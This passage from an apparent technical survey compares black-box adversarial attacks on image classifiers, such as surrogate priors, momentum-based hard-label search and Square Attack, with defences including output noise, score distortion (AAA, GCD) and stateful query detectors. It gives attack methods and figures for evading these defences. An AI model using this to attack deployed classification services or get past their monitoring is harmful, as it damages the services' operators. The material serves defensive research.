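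The results depend strongly on whether the surrogate resembles the target. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, Ma and colleagues measured the average l2 distance to the adversarial example after 10,000 queries. Against ResNet-101, a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the average distance from 4.75 to 2.16. Against a Swin transformer, the same surrogate reduced it only from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding ConViT, a network with transformer layers, reduced it to 4.90, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.58.

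Against another vision transformer, ViT, the ResNet-50 surrogate improved the average distance after 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3 without a prior) but made it worse after 10,000 (5.20 against 4.57). In theory, a prior for a picture of this size needs a cosine of only about 0.002 with the true gradient to help, but that result compares estimates that use the same number of directions, not the same number of queries. Measuring the slope along each prior takes a binary search, and the extra queries may outweigh the prior's benefit once it has become less similar to the true gradient. Ma and colleagues also found that using fewer random directions per step helps early in an attack and hurts later, so the choice of q may contribute to the worse result at 10,000 queries.

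### Momentum as a record of earlier directions

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added earlier directions to the same search in the form of momentum. Their attack ARS-OPT adapts the accelerated random search behind History-PARS. It keeps the current direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates earlier gradient estimates. At each step it measures the gradient at a point between them:

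θ̃ = (1 − a) θ + a m

It then updates both vectors from that point's measurements:

θ(new) = θ̃ − g₁ / L̂

m(new) = m − (ζ / a) g₂

L̂ is an upper estimate of the smoothness constant, and the algorithm sets a and ζ. The estimate g₁ is the projection that Prior-OPT uses. In g₂, the attacker enlarges the part from random directions, the same correction as in History-PARS. PARS-OPT is the version with surrogate gradients.

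In this method, an old estimate influences where the attacker measures next, but the attacker does not measure the slope along that estimate. A stale component therefore stays in m until later estimates cancel it, as in the bandit attack.

The table gives the mean l2 distance on 1,000 ImageNet images, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The surrogates for Inception-v4 are Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, and those for Swin are ResNet-50 and ConViT. An S in a name means the attack draws its random directions from a 56 × 56 × 3 space, a form of spatial prior. AHA, a 2021 attack, uses its past queries to choose new random changes.

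| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT (momentum) | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT-S, two surrogates | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |
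| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| AHA | 8.52 | 8.12 | 17.02 | 13.72 |

Surrogates made the largest difference in the untargeted attacks. In the longer targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S, which combines momentum with a spatial prior and uses no surrogate, was the best method on both networks. Adding two surrogates to it increased the final distance. AHA, which keeps a history, came second to the new methods on Inception-v4 but did badly on Swin.

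Momentum helped more in longer attacks. In targeted attacks on Swin, ARS-OPT's distance was 13% smaller than Sign-OPT's after 2,000 queries and 65% smaller after 20,000. This fits Cheng, Wu and Zhu's suggestion that their MNIST attacks were too short for acceleration to help.

However, some of ARS-OPT's gain over Sign-OPT may come from how it sets the step length. Sign-OPT searches for a good length at each step, whereas ARS-OPT sets it through L̂. The paper's ablation plots show values calculated from the theory, not the results of attacks with and without momentum. The proof that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps applies to an idealised version of the attack on a smooth, convex function, and the distance to a network's decision boundary may not be convex.

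Attacks on CLIP gave a similar result. After 10,000 queries, untargeted ARS-OPT brought 30.7% of the images within the distance limit, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT. With two surrogates, Prior-OPT reached 73.4% and PARS-OPT reached 78.8%.

### The same model nearby or another model at the same picture

An attacker already has old directions from earlier steps. Getting a surrogate's gradient requires a second model that distinguishes similar classes and one backward pass through it for each picture. Measuring the slope along either kind of direction takes one extra query if the target model returns scores, or a binary search if it returns only labels.

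Earlier directions and surrogate models fail in different circumstances. An earlier direction was estimated on the target model but at a different input, so it fails after a long step, on a sharply curved surface, or when the last step has already made all the progress available in that direction. A surrogate's gradient is computed at the current input but on a different model, so shortening the steps does not help if the two models rely on different features. More queries can improve a reused estimate each round, but they do not improve a surrogate unless the attacker retrains it.

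This explains why surrogates work well early in an attack and earlier directions work better in some long attacks. The projection estimator can include both, but each added direction requires one slope measurement.

### Random search

All of these attacks use queries to estimate a gradient before they change the input. Random search instead makes a random change, queries the result and keeps the change if the loss has risen. *Square Attack* (2019), by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, introduced the best-known version, which uses the square-shaped changes mentioned at the start.

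*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the procedure. The attacker picks a square's position and the change inside it at random. The square's side length follows a fixed schedule, starting large and shrinking during the attack. The perturbation uses the full budget at every step, so under an l-infinity budget the attacker makes the largest allowed change at once instead of building up to it in small steps.

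*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* tested Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception v3, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Square Attack failed on 0.4% of the images, compared with 4.6% for the bandit attack with both priors under the same budget and limit. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, Square Attack averaged about 260 queries per image and the bandit attack averaged 1,530.

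The two results come from separate experiments with different images, so the ratio of about six is approximate. A later rerun of the bandit attack had a median of 286 queries, compared with 31 for Square Attack. Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of images alone.

Random search keeps part of what made the bandit attack efficient. It builds on earlier successes, because each accepted change stays in the picture until a later one replaces it. Changing the picture in squares also exploits the similarity of neighbouring gradient values. If the values in a square mostly share a sign, changing the whole square in that direction raises the loss far more than changing each pixel in a random direction.

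This still relies on similar gradients. Suppose the loss is linear and the attacker switches every pixel in a square from −ε to +ε. The loss rises if the gradient values in the square add up to a positive number, which the attacker can check with a single query. The choice then remains correct for the rest of the attack because the gradient is the same everywhere. If the loss is nonlinear, later changes to other pixels can reverse the sign of that sum, so that the accepted change hurts the attack.

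Random search, however, only needs the signs of the gradient's sums over square regions to persist, which is a much weaker condition than a high cosine similarity. It also checks the loss at the new picture before accepting a change, so the loss never falls, even if the gradient changes direction completely. A finite-difference attack can lower the loss unless it checks each step, and its small probes provide information without changing the current picture.

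SimBA, another random search, takes one vector at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds it to the image or subtracts it. In the same Inception v3 test, it failed on 15.2% of the images and averaged 1,567 queries on the rest. Since both attacks keep accepted changes, this suggests that much of Square Attack's advantage comes from its large patches and immediate use of the full perturbation budget.

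### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent score-based attacks use Square Attack as their baseline. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with superpixels, which are compact areas of similar colour. The attack reverses the perturbation in one superpixel at a time and keeps each reversal if the loss does not fall. After trying every superpixel, it divides the image into smaller ones.

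In a test on a small network, compact areas of uniform colour gave the highest success rates. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that neighbouring gradient values differ more across sharp changes in brightness.

Superpixel Attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifying 87.3% of 5,000 ImageNet images after 1,000 iterations with a budget of 4/255, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack. These percentages include images the network misclassified before the attack. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient over progressively smaller sections, had the highest rate after 100 iterations, at 50.1% compared with 47.6% for Square Attack, but reached only 80.8% after 1,000.

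RIBA, the reinforcement-learning attack from 2026, makes more explicit use of past queries. It stores every perturbation it has tried and its result, and trains a very small network to predict the result from the perturbation. A second component uses these predictions to adjust the distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. The predictor uses past queries to estimate which changes will help, so it serves a similar purpose to a reused gradient estimate, although RIBA does not reuse one directly.

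The table gives mean and median queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Target | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 147 / 67 (100%) | 107 / 50 (100%) |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 221 / 31 (99.6%) | 239 / 66 (99.2%) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 204 / 102 (99.9%) | 311 / 79 (100%) |

RIBA did better than Square Attack on CIFAR-10, but the researchers had tuned RIBA's settings on that network and ran Square Attack with its suggested settings. On ViT-B/16, RIBA's median query count was lower than Square Attack's, but its mean was 52% higher. Other design choices also had large effects. In a smaller CIFAR-10 test, RIBA averaged 107 queries when it learned from log probabilities and 579 when it learned from the probabilities themselves.

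In RIBA, making more updates per query reduced the number of queries needed up to a point, after which the number rose slightly. The paper attributes this rise to training on increasingly outdated information. The running averages in ZOO had become outdated in a similar way in 2017.

Neither study ran the bandit attack or History-PRGF. They establish Square Attack as a strong standard for score-based attacks, but they do not test whether a well-tuned attack that measures the slope along its previous direction could match it on ImageNet. The evidence for using earlier estimates is stronger for hard-label attacks, based on the 2026 results of Xu and colleagues.

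Stored information seems to help score-based attacks most on difficult images. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779, although Square Attack was faster on a typical image. On an easy image, the first few large changes succeed before an attack that learns from its queries has collected much information.

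## Tests on classifiers that alter or monitor their answers

All the attacks described so far were tested on classifiers that return accurate answers. A service that hosts a classifier can instead alter the scores it returns, with random noise or deliberate distortion. It can also return accurate scores and monitor the queries for signs of an attack. Unlike adversarial training, these measures don't change the network's gradients, so gradients at nearby inputs stay as similar as before. The measures affect how much an attacker can learn about the gradients, or how long the attacker can keep querying.

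### Random noise in each query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence called RND, in which the service adds fresh Gaussian noise to every picture before classifying it. The noise has a standard deviation of ν for each number in the picture. An attacker who compares two pictures a distance h apart along a random direction u of length 1 then obtains

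f(x + hu + νw₁) − f(x + νw₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are independent draws of standard Gaussian noise. If the loss is linear over these distances, this difference is

h⟨g, u⟩ + ν⟨g, w₁ − w₂⟩

The first term is the signal the attacker wants, and the second is the error. For a random direction, the signal typically has a size of hG/√d, where G is the gradient's length. The error typically has a size of √2 νG. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore

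ρ = √2 ν√d / h

The gradient's length cancels out of the ratio of error to signal. A probe of length h changes each number in the picture by about μ = h/√d, so the ratio is √2 ν/μ. In their tests of averaging, Qin and colleagues used ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, which makes the error about 28 times as large as the signal.

If the service adds noise with standard deviation s to the loss value instead, the ratio becomes √2 s√d / (hG). This ratio depends on the gradient's length, so the same noise hides a small gradient more easily than a large one.

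An attacker can reduce either ratio by using a longer probe. When Qin and colleagues set both μ and ν to 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 pictures. But a probe that is too long makes the slope estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the bandit attack.

### What averaging recovers

Suppose the attacker measures q perpendicular random directions under this noise. The errors make the estimate longer by a factor of about √(1 + ρ²), but on average they do not change its inner product with the gradient. The expected squared cosine therefore falls from q/d to about

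(q/d) / (1 + ρ²)

At a ratio of 28, the attacker needs about 800 times as many directions for the same accuracy. In the convergence theorem of Qin and colleagues, the upper bound on the number of queries grows as (ν/μ + 0.71)², which makes it about 860 times the noiseless value at this ratio.

The attacker can also repeat each measurement M times and average the answers, which divides ρ² by M. With a fixed total of Q measurements, however, this leaves only Q/M different directions, and the squared cosine becomes

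(Q/d) / (M + ρ²)

In this linear model, repeating a measurement is never better than measuring a new direction. When ρ² is 800, the difference between one and ten repeats is only about 1%.

Carrying an estimate from step to step also averages out this noise, just as it averages out the errors from random directions while the gradient keeps its direction. The averaging takes no extra queries because it reuses measurements the attacker needs anyway.

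An attacker who measures the slope along an old direction should have a further advantage, because a good prior gives a much larger signal than a random direction. On Inception v3, a prior with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient gives a signal about 52 times as large, so noise that is 28 times the signal along a random direction would be about half the signal along this prior. This is a prediction from the linear model, and Qin and colleagues did not test an attack like History-PRGF.

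*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) estimates that adding noise to a classifier's outputs could raise the number of queries an attack needs to 10¹⁵ or more. It calculates how many times more steps the attack needs at a given noise level, then multiplies the query count without noise by that factor. The estimate is extrapolated from a simplified model of the attack rather than measured.

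### Tests of RND

Qin and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They tuned the probe length and the number of repeats in the attacker's favour. For the stronger noise, they first fine-tuned the networks on noisy images to preserve accuracy. The last three columns show how often each attack failed.

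| Dataset and defence | Accuracy without attack | NES | Bandit | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ν = 0.05, fine-tuned | 92.4% | 51.6% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, ν = 0.05, fine-tuned | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |

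The noise hurt the bandit attack much more than it hurt NES. One possible reason is that a large error stays in the bandit attack's stored guess until later corrections outweigh it. The test does not isolate this effect, because the two attacks differ in other ways.

The separate test of averaging used the short probes, with μ = 0.001. With a limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten repeats raised NES's failure rate slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. Even with ten times the query limit, NES failed on 69.1% of the images. These results fit the linear model. But the bandit attack's failure rate fell from 60.4% to 49.0% with the same 10,000-query limit, which the model does not predict. Settings chosen for accurate answers may make the bandit attack change too much in response to a single noisy correction, and averaging would reduce that effect.

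Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error that stays above zero however often the attacker repeats each query, and they conclude that averaging is of limited use. But an upper bound cannot show that an attack must fail. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would learn exact differences in the noise-averaged loss, which may be just as easy to attack.

### Scores that point the wrong way

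An attacker can average out random errors but not a consistent distortion. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents AAA, a defence based on this idea. It alters the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. An untargeted attacker tries to reduce the margin to zero, where the label changes.

AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of width τ and reverses the trend inside each one. If m is the true margin and c is the centre of its interval, the simplest version returns scores with a margin of

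c − (m − c)

The tests used τ = 6, so the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and has its centre at 3. A true margin of 5 is reported as 1, and a true margin of 1 is reported as 5. As an attack lowers the true margin within this interval, the reported margin rises, so the attack appears to be failing.

Inside an interval, the reported gradient is the exact opposite of the true one. An attacker who follows it from a true margin of 4 pushes the true margin up towards 6, while the reported margin falls towards 0. Just above 6, the next interval begins and the reported margin jumps to nearly 12. An attack that accepts only steps that lower the reported margin therefore gets stuck at a true margin below 6, with the picture still correctly classified.

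AAA leaves the predicted label unchanged and also adjusts the scores so that the stated confidence matches the network's accuracy more closely. The table shows accuracy after 2,500 queries. The l-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the networks were a WideResNet-28 and a WideResNet-50.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | RND | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 94.8% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
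| CIFAR-10, NES | 12.2% | 68.2% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, bandit | 41.0% | 41.7% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.1% | 49.2% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 77.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet, NES | 64.9% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, bandit | 65.8% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, Square Attack | 9.3% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

AAA's effect on the two gradient-estimation attacks is clear on CIFAR-10 but hard to judge on ImageNet, because neither attack was very effective against the undefended ImageNet network within 2,500 queries.

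These results also conflict with those of Qin and colleagues. Here, RND gave strong protection against NES on CIFAR-10 and almost none against the bandit attack, whereas they found the reverse. The reason may be that, according to the formula for ρ, the effect of a given amount of noise depends on the attack's probe length. The two studies also used different budgets and query limits, so neither result establishes that noise generally hurts an attack more when the attack carries its estimate forward.

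The simple version of AAA is weaker against an attacker who guesses that the trend may be reversed. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% under the ordinary attack but 57.3% when the attack followed the reported margin in the opposite direction. A second version replaces the jumps between intervals with a smooth wave, which reverses the slope over about 43% of each interval. It kept accuracy between 76% and 79% under the ordinary attack and two modified ones. The undefended network's accuracy was 39.4% under the ordinary attack. The tests used only 100 queries and did not include an adapted bandit attack.

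### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, instead choose the distortion by its effect on the input gradient. Let ŷ be the network's probabilities and ỹ the probabilities that the service returns. The margin f is the highest probability minus the second highest, and f̃ is the same margin computed from ỹ. Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) looks for the ỹ that solves

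minimise ⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩, subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. A negative inner product is best for the service, because following the reported gradient then moves the attacker away from success.

The problem is circular, because the gradient of f̃ depends on how the returned probabilities change with the picture, and the service has not chosen them yet. Javeri and colleagues get around this by assuming that the altered class scores respond to each pixel in the same way as the original scores. If J is the matrix of those responses, the ideal gradient with respect to the scores is

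−JᵀJ ∇f

where ∇f is here the gradient of the true margin with respect to the scores. A numerical optimiser then finds probabilities whose implied gradient points as closely as possible in this direction. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, to save time. If the result would change the top label, GCD corrects it, so the classifier's accuracy stays exactly the same. The defence adds about 15% to the time needed to classify a picture.

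The assumption about J is questionable because two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes, a fact that GCD exploits. The returned probabilities also differ more from the originals than the constraint suggests, probably because GCD rescales the probabilities and corrects the label after the optimisation. With ξ = 0.5, the average change over 1,000 ImageNet pictures was 0.58 and the largest was 1.25. The average for AAA was 0.28.

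The next table gives attack success rates on 1,000 pictures per dataset, with a limit of 1,000 queries and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The networks were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The random scaling defence multiplies all the class scores by a random factor, and AAA is the smooth version.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, bandit, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, bandit, l2 | CIFAR-10, Square Attack, l-infinity | ImageNet, bandit, l-infinity |
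|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 82.7% | 99.4% | 87.1% |
| Input noise | 41.5% | 11.6% | 80.5% | 45.6% |
| Output noise | 47.7% | 12.5% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| Random scaling | 25.1% | 4.2% | 47.3% | 47.8% |
| AAA | 38.1% | 3.3% | 43.4% | 37.9% |
| GCD | 28.1% | 0.9% | 30.7% | 35.7% |

GCD gave the best protection in three of these four tests. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it reduced the bandit attack's success rate under l-infinity from 76.5% to 21.9%, almost the same as AAA's 22.3%. AAA did better against Square Attack on the same model, with a success rate of 26.7% compared with 33.8% for GCD. The limit of 1,000 queries is a tenth of the one in *Prior Convictions*, so these tests do not show whether GCD stops an attack or only slows it down.

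### How far GCD turns the gradient

Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true and reported gradients during Square Attack. The average angle for each of ten ImageNet pictures ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, while the overall average for ten CIFAR-10 pictures stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. All these averages are below 90 degrees, so the typical reported gradient still pointed partly in the right direction. The theory, however, relies on a negative inner product to slow gradient estimation, which requires an angle above 90 degrees.

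Their theorem on random search gives the chance that a small random change appears helpful when it is harmful, or the reverse. Apart from a correction for curvature, this chance is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 27 degrees corresponds to wrong decisions 15% of the time. That rate seems too low to reduce Square Attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%, so the actual scores may cause wrong decisions more often than the angles imply. Successful runs of Square Attack against GCD took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of them probably succeeded through their first large changes, before the distorted scores could affect many decisions.

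The adaptive tests used two variants of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. The first averaged ten answers to each query and succeeded on 24.0% of the pictures against GCD and 21.9% against AAA. The second tried to learn and exploit the pattern of the defence, and succeeded on 30.1% against GCD and 40.5% against AAA. Averaging is a poor test of GCD, which returns the same answer every time. If the tests used the same l-infinity budget as before, both variants also did worse against GCD than the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 33.8%. These results therefore don't establish how well GCD would withstand an attack designed specifically for it. They also don't include an adapted bandit attack.

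### Whether a reused direction accumulates the bias

An attacker can average out random noise in a classifier's answers, so more queries bring the estimated gradient closer to a useful one. If the classifier distorts its answers consistently, more queries only bring the estimate closer to the distorted gradient, which limits its accuracy. For example, if the distorted gradient is always 50 degrees away from the true one, even a perfect estimate of it has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with the true gradient.

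Whether reuse makes this worse depends on whether the error in the reported gradient keeps its direction from step to step. An error that changes direction partly cancels in a carried-over estimate, as random noise does, while one that keeps its direction accumulates along with the useful part. GCD computes its distortion from the network's probabilities and their response to each pixel, both of which should often change little between nearby pictures. The similarity that normally helps the attacker would then also help preserve the error. Checking the slope along the old direction would not reveal the problem, because the service distorts that answer too.

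With AAA, the old direction stays on the right line but can point the wrong way along it. The sign flips where the reported trend reverses, so an attacker who remeasures the slope at every step would keep turning back.

Neither study compared the same attack with and without a carried-over direction, so the effect of reusing one can only be inferred. The available comparisons give no sign that reuse makes an attack especially vulnerable to these defenses. On CIFAR-10, AAA prevented 89% of the accuracy loss that NES caused and 69% of the loss from the bandit attack. GCD reduced the success of the bandit attack and of Square Attack, which carries no gradient estimate, by about the same amount.

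Hard-label attacks avoid the distortion because they use only the predicted label, which both AAA and GCD leave unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not protect against these attacks.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Old gradient estimates are useful to an attacker because the queries are close together, and a service that records earlier queries can look for this closeness. The two query points in a round of the bandit attack are at most about 0.2 apart in l2 distance, while two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 100 apart.

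Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that keeps a separate record of each user account's queries in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A small neural network converts each picture into a code of 256 numbers and is trained to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture. The codes take less storage than full pictures and change less when someone shifts or rotates a picture slightly. For every new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its record.

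The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause a false alarm if a user submitted them in random order. They then ran two targeted, label-only attacks with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

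Boundary Attack is an early hard-label attack that moves along the decision boundary. Both attacks caused one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attacks still succeeded, but the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Using fewer queries reduces detections proportionally but does not eliminate them. At the same rate, the bandit attack's median of 286 queries in the ImageNet rerun would cause about five detections. This figure is only illustrative, because the researchers did not measure the detection rate for the bandit attack or on ImageNet.

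### Patterns in the changes between queries

Legitimate users also submit similar pictures, such as successive frames of a video. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore built GWAD, a detector that examines how the queries change instead of how close they are. It takes the change from each query to the next, δ(i) = x(i) − x(i−1), and computes the cosine between successive changes.

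The geometry of random directions gives this cosine a characteristic value during an attack. NES queries the points x + u, x − u, x + w and x − w, where u and w are random vectors of equal length a and nearly perpendicular. The first change is −2u and the second is u + w. Their inner product is −2a², and their lengths are 2a and √2a, so the cosine is

−2a² / (2a × √2a) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

An attack that queries only one side, at x + u, x + w and x + z, changes its input by w − u and then by z − w, and these changes have a cosine of −0.5. Park and colleagues found strong peaks at these two values for NES and HopSkipJumpAttack. The values do not depend on the image or the network, which helps explain why a detector trained on CIFAR-10 attacks also worked on ImageNet.

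GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and passes it to a small neural network. It detected at least 99.4% of the sampled attack sequences for each of six attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it detected Boundary Attack 99.98% of the time, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA, two earlier detectors that compare compact codes of the pictures. GWAD also detected QEBA and SurFree every time, though neither attack was in its training data. The study did not include the bandit attack.

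The false-alarm rates depended heavily on the kind of legitimate traffic:

| Legitimate queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving vehicle | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

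A service with a million legitimate queries a day would have about 300 false alarms at a false positive rate of 0.03%. At 18%, it could not cancel accounts automatically. Researchers have also designed attacks to evade such detectors, with considerable success against some of the earlier ones.

### Commercial services

The published tests of RND, AAA, GCD, stateful detection and GWAD described here used research datasets and networks that the researchers controlled, so they provide no direct evidence of how a commercial service would respond to an attack. The stateful-detection paper names Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision as examples of services that returned only a label to users in 2019. Altering the scores would not protect such a service, but monitoring could. The false-alarm rate of monitoring would depend on how similar customers' own pictures are to one another, which tests on shuffled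 research datasets cannot establish.
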